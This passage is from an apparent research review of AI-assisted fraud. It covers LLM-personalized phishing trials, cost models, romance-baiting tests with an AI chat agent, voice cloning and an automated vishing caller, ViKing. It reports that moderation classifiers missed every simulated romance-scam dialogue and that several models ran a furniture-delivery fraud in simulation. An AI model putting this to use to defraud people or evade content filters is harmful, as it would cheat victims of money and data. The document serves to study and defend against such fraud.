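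The odds that a person would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each added level of personal detail in the email, and roughly doubled over the three steps from the least detailed emails to the most detailed. For example, if 20% of people would have opened the link in the least detailed email, about 34% would have done so in the most detailed one. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose much less, by 2.4 points per level on a 100-point scale.

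The two experiments used different kinds of information, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Braunschweig one. Participants in the survey supplied the facts themselves, so the facts were correct and relevant to their work, whereas the Braunschweig system had to guess from web pages which facts mattered. Even in the survey, Francia and colleagues found that incorrect or vague details made people suspicious. So did details that didn't suit the channel, for example when an email raised something a colleague would normally mention in person.

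Among participants who said they wouldn't open the link, fewer also chose to report the more personal emails, and more chose to delete them. An employer's security team learns about a campaign from reports, so a tailored email might stay undetected for longer even when it fools nobody. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants were saying what they would do. They also knew that every message was fake, so their answers are a poor guide to how many people would click on a real phishing email, though a better guide to which of two messages looks more genuine.

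In a thesis from Milan, Maroni (2026) found that personalized AI emails drew a substantially higher click rate than a traditional generic message, even among people who knew about technology. This adds a little support, but the comparison again changed both the writer and the tailoring, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI writing.

### How 54% and 10% can both be right

The volunteer trial's 54% and Braunschweig's 10% come from very different situations, but people often quote them as if they were competing estimates of the same thing.

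| | Volunteers | Braunschweig staff |
|---|---|---|
| How they joined | Signed up for a gift card | Compulsory drill |
| What they expected | "Targeted marketing emails" | Phishing, after a warning a week earlier |
| What the AI started from | Affiliation and field of work, supplied by the person | An email address |
| Model that wrote the emails | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A 14-billion-parameter model |
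| Generic email | 12% | 6%, among people with profiles |
| Human expert's email | 54% | 24% |
| Tailored AI email | 54% | 10% |

In the last three rows, generic emails and emails by human experts both worked about twice as well on the volunteers as on the staff. Neither kind involved an AI tool gathering information, so the doubling probably comes mostly from the people and the setting. The volunteers had not been warned about phishing and had just used the addresses they gave, whereas some of the Braunschweig accounts may have been dormant.

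Tailored AI emails, however, did five times as well with the volunteers. If the setting explains a factor of two, a factor of about two and a half is left to explain. The obvious explanations are the volunteer trial's stronger model and better starting information. Its tool found correct and sufficient information for 88% of its targets.

This arithmetic is crude because the volunteers' control group produced only three clicks and the experts in the two trials did different jobs. But it suggests that neither figure is a mistake, and that a better model would have raised the 10%, but not to 54%.

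Click rates also differ widely between organizations even without AI. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analyzes phishing drills at 36 organizations, with more than 68,000 delivered emails, and reports significant differences between industries. Neither one university's staff nor 101 volunteers around university campuses can represent everyone who might receive a phishing email.

The Braunschweig figure is the better starting point for an employer wondering how its trained staff would fare against a cheap automated campaign. Czybik and colleagues argue that it may still be too low for a real attack, because criminals don't send a warning first and may use better models. But it could also be too high, because the university had told its mail filter to let the emails in. The volunteer figure is more useful for showing that a fully automatic system can produce emails that are very persuasive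 to people who aren't expecting phishing.

### What security companies make of the figures

Companies that sell phishing protection cite the more alarming number. Adaptive Security, for example, gives click rates of 54% for AI phishing and 12% for "traditional campaigns". Both figures match the volunteer trial. If they come from that trial, the comparison leaves out the emails written by human experts, which also reached 54% and so beat traditional phishing by the same margin.

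The "traditional campaign" was also a single spam email that 3 of 26 people clicked on. The 54% rate came from one tool tested on volunteers at universities, so it is weak evidence about AI-generated phishing in general, much of which isn't tailored to anyone.

Hoxhunt, a phishing-training company, has much more data, but its best-known recent figure measures how common AI-generated phishing emails are, not how many people they fool. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 50 million real and simulated attacks on four million users. For most of 2025, AI-generated emails made up less than 5% of the attacks Hoxhunt observed, but their number rose 14-fold late in the year.

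That is evidence about how many attackers use AI, provided Hoxhunt can reliably recognize AI-written emails, but it doesn't show that the emails work better. Attackers would have good reason to switch to AI even if each email fooled no more people than before, because tailoring one automatically costs a few cents.

### A trial that could settle the question

Nobody has yet run a large trial that separately varies whether a human or an AI writes the email and whether it is tailored to the recipient, while keeping everything else the same. The Braunschweig study came closest, but its four kinds of email used different pretexts, and only 99 people received a tailored email written by a human.

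A better trial would compare the same four groups, with generic and tailored emails each written by an AI and by a skilled person, but everyone receiving them would have a similar amount of public information about them. The AI and the person would work from the same list of perhaps 20 subjects, so that no single story could decide the outcome. The trial would also run at several organizations outside universities. It would use a leading current model alongside a small one, because the models in the two main trials date from early 2025 or before.

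It would also record more than clicks. Bethany and colleagues logged whether employees entered data, without saving the passwords themselves, and whether they reported the email. A tailored email might attract curious clicks from people who then balk at the login page, or it might win enough trust that they type in a password. A higher click rate would mean less harm in the first case than in the second.

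Such a trial is manageable if it only needs to detect a fairly large difference. Researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% click rate from a 15% one. At the Braunschweig pace of seven minutes per email, the human writer would need about 80 hours. Telling 10% from 12% would take about 3,800 people per group and 440 hours of writing, which may explain why nobody has tried.

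Consent is a harder obstacle than labor. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field trial would have meant sending employees deceptive emails about their real coworkers and projects. The Braunschweig researchers had to get approval from data protection officers and the staff council, warn everyone beforehand and read every email before it went out. Recruiting volunteers avoids some of these problems, but volunteers know to expect a test. A reasonable compromise would be to ask employees months ahead to agree to realistic tests at unannounced times, and to send the emails once most of them have stopped thinking about it.

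## What automation does to the cost and reach of fraud

How much money AI saves an attacker depends mainly on what a human writer would earn. Whether cheaper messages lead to more theft also depends on how easily criminals can get money from the extra victims.

### The price of a click

Czybik and colleagues generated 4,010 tailored emails for about $120, or three cents each. Web searches cost $20, and 50 hours on a rented graphics processor would have cost about $100. They sent 3,310 of the emails, which drew 330 clicks, so each click cost about 30 cents.

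The researcher who wrote 100 emails by hand took about 11 hours and 40 minutes and got 24 clicks. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each click cost about $15, nearly 50 times what it cost with AI. But many fraudsters earn far less than $30 an hour. At $2.25, which Heiding and colleagues use as the global average wage, a click from a handwritten email costs $1.09.

| | Clicks | Total cost | Cost per click |
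|---|---|---|---|
| AI, at three cents an email | 330 | $99 | $0.30 |
| AI, on a $150 budget | 330 | $150 | $0.45 |
| Person at $30 an hour | 24 | $350 | $14.58 |
| Person at $2.25 an hour | 24 | $26 | $1.09 |

The table has a second row because Czybik and colleagues also give a budget of $150 for the 3,310 emails. Their itemized costs cover only searching and writing, not web domains, delivery or cashing out. A criminal would have to keep buying domains, because filters start blocking each one after roughly 100 emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that domains cost about a cent per email, which would raise the AI's cost per click to 40 cents.

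Generic phishing is cheaper still. If domains cost a cent per email, the generic emails to people with public profiles cost about 19 cents per click. Tailoring can still be worth the money because an attacker has a limited number of addresses. At the comparison group's click rate, generic emails to the same 3,310 people would have drawn about 180 clicks. Tailoring added roughly 150 more for $99, or about 65 cents per extra click.

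The same reasoning can favor human writers. At 24 clicks per 100 emails, the researcher would have drawn about 800 clicks from the 3,310 people, but the work would have taken almost ten weeks full-time. At $30 an hour, the extra clicks over the AI's total are worth paying for only if each earns the attacker more than about $25. So a criminal may still prefer a person for a short list of rich targets, but would choose the AI for thousands of ordinary addresses.

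### Where "50 times" comes from

Heiding and colleagues went further and estimated profits. They concluded that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. Their model comes down to this:

profit per target = p × q × m − w × t − C

The inputs are:

- p, the click rate, is 54% for both the AI and the human expert, as in their trial with volunteers.
- q, the share of clicks that earn money, is 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%, borrowed from legitimate online marketing.
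- m, the payoff from each paying victim, is $136, an industry estimate.
- w, the hourly wage the phisher could earn elsewhere, is $34.55 in the United States or $2.25 abroad.
- t, the time spent on each target, is one minute with AI and 30 minutes for the expert.
- C, the other costs of each email, is five cents with AI and one cent without.

At the highest q and the lower wage, each target brings in about $5.80 on average, whoever writes the email. The expert's half hour costs $1.13, which leaves about $4.70. With AI, about $5.70 is left after paying for a minute of the operator's time and the computing. AI therefore raises the profit per target by only about a fifth. But an operator using AI gets through 60 targets an hour, compared with the expert's two, so the hourly profit is $342 instead of $9.40.

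That is a ratio of 36. The figure of 50 probably dates from the 2024 version of the paper, in which Heiding and colleagues used a Russian wage of $5.47 and got $338.60 against $6.10, a ratio of about 55. With the newer wage and the middle value of q, the ratio is 82. The ratio varies this much because the expert barely earns more than the alternative wage, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large result. At American wages the expert loses money, so there is no meaningful ratio.

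These hourly profits also leave out the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. Spread over 3,000 targets, that cost would cut the AI's profit from $342 an hour to about $20. Spread over 10,000, it would cut it to about $245, so the large multiples apply only to large campaigns. An AI campaign breaks even at about 2,800 targets at the highest q, 9,900 at the middle one and 46,000 at the lowest.

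The article also says that AI becomes more profitable than the human expert at around 5,000 targets, but its own inputs imply about 16,000. The expert would need 8,000 hours to write to 16,000 people, or about four years of full-time work, so in practice the AI can run a campaign that no single expert could.

The ratio depends on three assumptions about time. The first is the one minute per target allotted to the AI. The fully automated process needs no human time for each email, so the minute is a rough allowance. Doubling it would halve the ratio, and cutting it to a few seconds would raise the ratio into the hundreds.

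The second is the 30 minutes of expert time that the model counts for each recipient, even though the experts sent all 24 people the same email. If they had spent half an hour in total, they would have earned about $277 an hour, and AI's advantage would shrink to about 1.2 times. Heiding and colleagues have a reason for counting more time, since one email wouldn't suit a varied audience, but one email probably wouldn't get 54% of that audience to click either. The model also counts 15 minutes per recipient for the spam email, which a criminal would write only once, and this is largely why ordinary phishing looks unprofitable in it.

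The third is the time it takes to get money from someone who has clicked, which Heiding and colleagues acknowledge the model leaves out. Automating the email helps less when most of the work comes afterwards. If getting the money takes one hour of work per paying victim, the ratio falls from 36 to about 11. If it takes five hours, the ratio falls to about 4.

Heiding and colleagues also found that having a leading model read 1,000 incoming emails costs between $3 and $9, which is less per email than the attacker pays. But the defender has to screen all the legitimate mail too. If about 1% of emails are phishing, an industry estimate they cite, screening costs between 34 and 89 cents for each phishing email that arrives, compared with the five cents it cost to write and send. Screening can still be worthwhile, because a successful attack costs the victim far more than that.

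### Scams that run on conversation

Automation could save much more labor on a romance scam, which can take weeks of daily chat, than on an email, which takes minutes to write. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied "romance-baiting", a romance scam that ends in a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, using workers they have trafficked.

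Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the others included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The scams have three stages. Low-level staff first send out messages and drop people who seem poor or skeptical. They then chat with the remaining targets for weeks, following a playbook. Once a victim trusts them, they hand the victim over to senior staff, who get the money.

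Gressel and colleagues report that 87% of the labor goes into the first two stages, which consist mostly of scripted text. That figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar that they mapped in detail. Other insiders said the work was split the same way, but the exact share may differ elsewhere.

The researchers then tested whether an AI could do the chatting. They told volunteers, recruited mostly around a university, that they would get to know two people over seven days on WhatsApp. One was a staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that delayed its replies and made small typing errors. The volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless phone app.

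Of the 22 people who finished, 10 (46%) did what the AI asked and 4 (18%) did what the human asked. They also rated the AI higher on emotional trust and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

With so few people, the compliance rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the humans. Since everyone had both partners, the strength of the evidence also depends on how many people complied with both. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The higher trust ratings are firmer evidence, with a p-value of 0.007 for the overall score.

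The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. Gressel and colleagues accept that their staff probably did worse than a syndicate's would. The trial therefore supports the claim that an AI can keep up a friendly relationship for a week without most people seeing through it, but it is weak evidence that AI beats professional scammers.

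Ten of the 32 people who enrolled also dropped out, which the researchers attributed to a lack of time or interest. Real scammers lose such people too, and their targets don't have to chat for 15 minutes a day. The trial can't show how well an AI would keep strangers talking when they were free to ignore it.

### Why the filters caught nothing

Gressel and colleagues also tested three moderation tools, which developers use to screen what a chatbot writes: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of chat. Experts on these scams checked a sample for realism.

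The tools correctly detected none of the dialogues. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's 2.0% and Google's 1.6%, but the researchers judged every flag a false alarm. In one case, a tool classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

The romance scams were hard to detect mainly because the dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money. Until then, a romance scam looks like two people getting to know each other, and no single message is harmful. Llama Guard did much better on scams with a visible demand, flagging 97.6% of fake tax calls written as dialogues and 75.6% of overpayment scams. The OpenAI and Google tools flagged none of these either, because they are designed mainly to catch abusive language.

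So the zero shows that these tools don't protect against this use of AI, but the scams may still be detectable. Gressel and colleagues propose software that monitors the whole conversation for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investment. It would need to distinguish scams from real relationships in which people discuss money.

### AI inside the scam compounds

Scam compounds already use AI, but mostly to help their workers. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT daily. They pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, translated conversations, or asked for a more polished tone. Face-swapping on short video calls was also routine. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as having one worker run several AI-assisted chats at once, and nobody reported a scam that ran without people. Insiders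 said cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for a model.

Reports from 2026 suggest that scam compounds still need many people. Deccan Chronicle's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) describes an Indian man whose captors gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. If four days is typical, AI may have sped up work that used to take weeks, but a person was still doing it. CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) covers an investigation that found American technology powering "a revolution in the scam industry".

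*Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes a job advertisement from late October for a model to work nights in Pakistan at $4,000 to $5,000 a month. A Cambodian security analyst who has reviewed thousands of such advertisements says it resembles recruitment for video calls in romance scams. Syndicates would have little reason to pay that much if face-swapping software could already do the whole job.

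Gressel and colleagues expect police raids to push syndicates towards automation, because software doesn't need a guarded building. Amnesty International counted 86 scam compounds in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). There were also signs that the compounds were splitting into smaller sites, some in residential areas. Smaller sites would fit a shift to automation, which needs fewer workers, but they are also easier to hide.

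Cost may no longer be a barrier to short scams. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works at the security software company F-Secure, tested whether ten current models would run a common marketplace fraud, in which a seller offers free furniture and takes a delivery fee for goods that never arrive. Models played both the seller and the buyer in 1,200 conversations, and 61% ended with the buyer paying in advance. Running both sides cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. A person paid $2.25 an hour would earn 1.5 cents in 24 seconds.

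The 61% figure is weak evidence of how many people would pay, because Squire had instructed all the buyers to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery. Most needed little persuading. Buyers told to insist on evidence of a real, findable person paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. Models also differed widely. xAI's Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, while Kimi, a Chinese model, collected payment in 99. The study is better evidence about labor costs, and it shows that an AI now costs less than almost any worker for a three-message scam. A romance scam needs far more text, and no one seems to have published a comparable cost figure for one or repeated the seven-day trial.

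### Were messages ever the bottleneck?

Cheaper messages help criminals most if a shortage of messages was limiting fraud. *Phishing and Money Mules* implies that it wasn't, since thieves were short of mules rather than passwords. Fraud may also be limited by money launderers' capacity and by the number of people who have savings and are willing to trust a stranger.

In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (November 2026) simulated what would happen to scammers facing AI decoys if mule accounts were the limit. A decoy poses as a victim until the scammer reveals the mule account that should receive the money, which a bank can then close. Each scammer began with 50 mule accounts, and all 16 simulated campaigns ended when those ran out.

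Contacting eight times as many people a day only shortened the campaign from sixteen hours to two. Cutting the cost of each message to an eighth raised the profit per conversation by more than a third. But the scammers then spent longer talking to decoys and lost their accounts faster, so they earned about the same in total.

This result depends largely on the assumption that scammers can't replace lost accounts, but real syndicates can recruit more mules or use cryptocurrency. When scammers in the same simulation contacted eight times as many people and the number of decoys stayed the same, each conversation was less likely to be with a decoy. The same 50 accounts then lasted for almost four times as many conversations, and total profit rose about sevenfold. Even with a fixed supply of mules, automation raises profit if defenders don't add decoys at the same pace.

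Florêncio and Herley explained that the original argument rested on American rules that protect consumers whose passwords are stolen. According to jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012), the journalist Brian Krebs objected at the time that the main victims were small and mid-sized businesses, which bear such losses themselves. His objection bears more on who loses the money than on whether thieves need mules.

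More importantly, many victims now send the money themselves. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks behind Zelle, a payment service. When customers were tricked into paying in 2023, these banks reimbursed them only 12% of the time. Even for payments the customer had not authorized, the rate was 38%, down from 62% in 2019. When banks rarely reverse payments, mules risk less and should be easier to recruit.

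Syndicates also seem able to launder very large sums. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that accounts linked to scams laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years. The estimate doesn't show whether syndicates could launder more than they already do.

For romance scams, the staffing figures are direct evidence that conversation was a major cost. They also give an upper limit on the savings from automation. If every worker cost the same and AI did all the work of the 87% for free, labor per victim would cost about an eighth of what it does now. The actual saving would be smaller, because managers cost more than trafficked workers and AI isn't free. Insiders also said that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with the final stage. If automated chat produced eight times as many trusting victims, those people would become the new bottleneck until the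 syndicate trained more.

Smaller thefts also become worthwhile when conversation costs pennies. An AI could pursue the poorer targets whom compound workers drop, or run Squire's $70 delivery scam on thousands of people at once. The objection therefore seems strongest for stolen bank passwords, which were plentiful before AI, and weakest for frauds in which people spend weeks persuading a victim to pay.

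### Evidence that would settle it

Criminal prices would be a good test of whether laundering capacity limits fraud. If AI is giving criminals more victims than they can launder money from, they should be bidding up the price of mule accounts and launderers' commissions. If those prices stay flat while thefts grow, laundering wasn't the limit. Researchers would need to follow the prices for several years and allow for police action, which can also make mules more expensive.

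Researchers could also use account bans to test whether AI increases scammers' income. AI companies sometimes ban a whole scam network at once, and many scammers collect payment in cryptocurrency, whose transactions are public. Researchers who knew a network's wallet addresses could compare its income before and after a ban with that of similar networks that kept their access. A sharp fall would show that AI had been increasing the network's income. If income didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the scammers might have switched to another model within a day.

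The seven-day trial would be fairly easy to improve by having both partners recommend the same app and by using experienced salespeople, who would make a tougher comparison than briefly trained staff. With separate groups, about 45 people in each would usually be enough to confirm a gap as wide as 46% versus 18%.

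## Cloned voices and automated calls

Phone scams used to need a person on the line for every victim, so wages limited their scale, as they did for romance scams. Software can now place the call and hold the conversation in someone else's voice. How much this helps criminals depends on whether listeners notice an artificial voice, whether they comply, and how often cloned voices work on real targets. These are separate questions. For example, someone may realize that a caller is a machine and still read out a password, since legitimate companies use automated callers too.

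### How cloning and automated calls work

Developers train a voice-cloning system on recordings of many speakers, so it needs only a short sample of a new voice. According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), an encoder condenses the sample into a description of the voice's main characteristics. A decoder then applies those characteristics to new text or to a recording of another speaker. The system can also convert speech live, so a scammer talks into a microphone and the victim hears a relative's voice. *PITCH* (2024) lists live conversion as the most targeted of the four main kinds of phone scam, and robocalls as the least.

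Adank and Wang (2026) say a high-quality voice clone can be made from as little as 10 seconds of recorded speech, according to Neuroscience News. They also found that clones were up to 13.4% easier to understand in background noise than the people they imitated, so a noisy line may not hinder an attacker much. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio produced an 85% match to the original voice, but a match score doesn't measure how many listeners the clone would fool.

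An automated call links three kinds of software. Speech recognition turns the person's words into text. A language model, instructed on what role to play and what information to get, writes a reply based on the conversation so far. A speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud, and the cycle repeats until one side hangs up.

Timing is the weak point of fully automated voice phishing (vishing). In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system called ViKing to make such calls. In a quarter of its calls, the average silence before a reply was longer than 2.1 seconds. ViKing also tended to interrupt people who paused, for example while spelling out a password, because it treated the pause as the end of their turn.

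### Whether listeners can tell

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two recordings of each person. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who weren't told that some clips might be artificial, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners typically answered "same person" about 80% of the time.

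A separate group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The 80% figure is closer to a scam victim's situation, because the victim is wondering who is calling, not whether the voice is synthetic. The 61% figure applies to people who are already suspicious.

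*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) ran a larger version of the identity test with a newer commercial system and the voices of 100 American public figures. Its 1,290 listeners took a clone for the real speaker only 59% of the time. But they were also much worse at matching two real recordings, so the lower figure may not mean that people have become better at recognizing clones.

| Share of answers that were "same person" | 220 ordinary speakers (2024) | 100 public figures (2026) |
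|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

The first column gives the median listener's result and the second gives an average over pairs, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. In both, though, the clones fall roughly 75% to 80% of the way from a stranger's voice to the real person's. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from different interviews and podcasts, and a person can sound quite different from one day to the next, which probably made every pair harder to match.

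Clones also vary in quality. Tang and Groh tested clones against the speakers whose voices were cloned, and for 26% of the clones, most listeners thought they were hearing a different person.

Cloned voices sound more human than generic AI voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played a mix of clones, generic AI voices and real recordings to 50 people in Britain. Listeners called 70% of the clones human, compared with 72% of the real voices and 39% of the generic AI voices. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which removed some of the cues that a voice was real. In Barrington and colleagues' test, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um".

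Lavan and colleagues also found that people judge a voice partly by what else they have heard. In two earlier experiments, different listeners heard the same 40 real recordings. They judged 81% of the recordings to be human when the other voices were generic AI ones, but only 62% when the others were clones. We therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from one listening test applies to another, let alone to a phone call.

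#### Are people getting worse at it?

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, slightly less than the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. But they accepted only 64.1% of real recordings as real, down from 72.7%.

Players mistook more real clips for fakes in the later game than in the earlier one but caught no more fakes, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the signs of synthesis as well as before and are simply more suspicious. But suspicion alone would have led players to catch more fakes too. More likely, the fakes improved and the extra suspicion roughly made up for it. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a scammer to obtain. The trend is uncertain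 because the two games used different recordings, including different real ones.

#### Results below chance

Scoring explains much of why a few studies report that listeners did worse than guessing. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of simulated scam calls to 22 people, who classified 37.5% of them correctly. The researchers call this below chance, but they allowed "unsure" as an answer and counted it as wrong, and picking at random among the three answers would score 33%.

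People in the same study took pauses, "um"s and stumbles as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for the AI voices.

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) had 47 people mark the parts of each recording that sounded artificial. They report that listeners did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech. Listeners were scored on the share of fifth-of-a-second slices they marked correctly, so someone who flagged only two odd moments in an entirely fake clip would have got most of it wrong. Listeners did rate real and synthetic voices differently on how mechanical or expressive they sounded, which suggests that they heard a difference without recognizing it as a sign of synthetic speech.

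*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies and found that many put people's detection accuracy between 60% and 80%. That is a fair summary for people who know they are being tested. Barrington and colleagues expect inattentive people to do worse. Gohsen and colleagues tested something similar by giving 30 people a light memory task while they listened, and the task made no general difference to accuracy. But a parent frightened by a scam call is under a different kind of strain, and a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

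#### Familiar voices, phone lines and practice

Most of these listeners didn't know the person they were hearing, whereas many scams imitate a relative or a boss. Evidence on familiar voices is old and limited. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) cloned a professor's voice and played eleven fakes to several groups, including one of 17 colleagues and other faculty members. On average, listeners spotted 37% of the fakes. This shows that knowing someone doesn't guarantee recognizing a fake, but a test of one cloned voice can't show how much it helps.

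There also seems to be no published listening test of clones over phone-quality audio. Ordinary phone lines cut off higher frequencies, which may contain traces of synthesis, and people expect voices to sound a little odd on a bad line. Clones are therefore probably harder to spot on the phone than in these experiments. A live conversation gives other clues, such as a long silence before each reply, if software generates the replies, but a scammer using live voice conversion can respond normally.

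Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong told players after every clip whether they had been right, and accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. In the experiment reported in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech But Does Not Improve Behavioral Discrimination* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but didn't make them better at identifying it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider research that short training in what to listen for can make people less uncertain but doesn't close the gap in their ability to detect fake speech.

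### Whether an automated caller gets information

Figueiredo and colleagues tested ViKing on 240 paid volunteers, who played a secretary at a fictitious company. Each volunteer had a page of company information, some of it sensitive, and took three calls. Two callers made harmless requests, and the third tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number or the secretary's password or social security number. The volunteers didn't know that software was making the calls.

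Overall, 124 of the 240 (52%) gave the information away. The researchers ran the experiment in four waves of 60 people, with stronger warnings each time:

| What the instructions told the "secretary" | Disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Also, don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| Also, examples of what counts as sensitive | 23 of 60 | 38% |
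| Also, the company has suffered such phone attacks before | 20 of 60 | 33% |

The warnings very probably worked, since a drop from 77% to 33% is far too large to be chance, though the last step, from 38% to 33%, could easily be chance. Figueiredo and colleagues recruited the waves one after another rather than randomly assigning people to them, so differences between the groups may account for a little of the effect. Participants had also read the warning only minutes earlier, and employees may not remember a training course as well months later.

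The caller's success also varied with the kind of information it sought. It got the phone number from 61% of people, the social security number from 50% and the password from 44%, based on a count of the failures for each target. The phone number disclosures are less alarming than the others, because a secretary might reasonably give the chief executive's number to someone who claims to be a business partner.

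Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 put the caller off instead of refusing, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email. They stopped the attack without having to decide whether the caller was genuine, and calling back on a known number works in much the same way.

#### Recognizing a machine didn't protect people

After the calls, the researchers revealed that the callers were AI and asked when people had noticed. 82% said they had realized immediately or after a few exchanges. The other 43 people did not, so at least 81 of the 124 who gave information away must have been among those who said they had noticed. Some of them probably realized only in hindsight, and others may have noticed during a different call. Even so, a good number of people probably knew they were talking to a machine and gave it information anyway.

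Listening tests are therefore a poor guide to how many people will fall for a phone scam. More realistic voices do seem to help scammers, since people who found ViKing's voice more realistic were somewhat more likely to disclose information. But the correlation was weak (0.2, where 1 is perfect), and people who had cooperated may have rated the voice more favorably afterward.

#### What the experiment leaves out

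ViKing used stock voices from ElevenLabs' library and didn't imitate anyone the volunteers knew. The 52% is therefore evidence about automated conversation, not voice cloning. In Lavan and colleagues' test, clones passed for human far more often than generic AI voices did, and an attacker can also use a clone to exploit people's trust in a particular person. Both suggest that a cloned voice would do better, but the ViKing experiment didn't measure how much better.

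The role-play could have biased the result in either direction. Volunteers had nothing of their own to lose, and their role was to help callers, which makes disclosure easier. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made some wary. Figueiredo and colleagues say their figures can't be applied directly to the real world.

The researchers also didn't have people make the same calls for comparison. A skilled human caller might have persuaded more or fewer of the volunteers, so the experiment doesn't measure what the AI added. It does show that software from 2024 could run the whole conversation without help.

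#### The cost of a call

An attempt took 109 seconds on average and cost 38.5 cents, 72% of which went on the synthetic voice. Dividing by the success rate gives a cost per success of 50 cents against unwarned people and $1.16 against the most strongly warned. These figures apply only to answered calls, and the volunteers answered because they were expecting them.

A low-paid human caller could have been cheaper than ViKing. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, 109 seconds of work costs about 7 cents. If phone charges are the same for both, ViKing was cheaper only than callers who earned more than about $11.60 an hour. Counting the time human callers spend waiting between calls would lower that threshold, and software can make hundreds of calls at once. But at 2024 prices, a scam compound with plenty of workers had little financial reason to replace them with software.

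### How often cloned voices work on real targets

None of these experiments measures how often a cloned voice persuades a real person to send money. Calculating that rate requires both the number of calls made and the number that succeeded, and public cases usually include only one of these.

Frauds make the news because they worked. The €95 million theft from an Italian bank proves that a cloned voice can be part of a very large fraud, but nobody outside the gang knows how many similar calls failed. With the robocall that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, the missing figure is the number of successes. Barrington and colleagues cite an estimate that tens of thousands of voters received the call, and report that the fake audio cost $150, but they don't say how many people stayed at home because of it.

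Security companies' surveys can't fill this gap. Müller and Choong, for example, say that voice-cloning phone scams are widespread, citing a 2023 report by McAfee, which sells security software. A survey can measure how many people believe they received such a call. But the listening tests show that people often can't tell a cloned voice from a real one, and when cloned calls are rare, mistaken reports outnumber correct ones.

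Suppose 1,000 people each receive a scam call, and 50 of the callers use a cloned voice. If they judged voices as accurately as Barrington and colleagues' listeners did, the people called would correctly identify about 30 of the clones. They would also mistake about 310 of the 950 human callers for AI. In a survey, they would report 340 cloned-voice scams instead of 50, and fewer than one in ten of those reports would be right.

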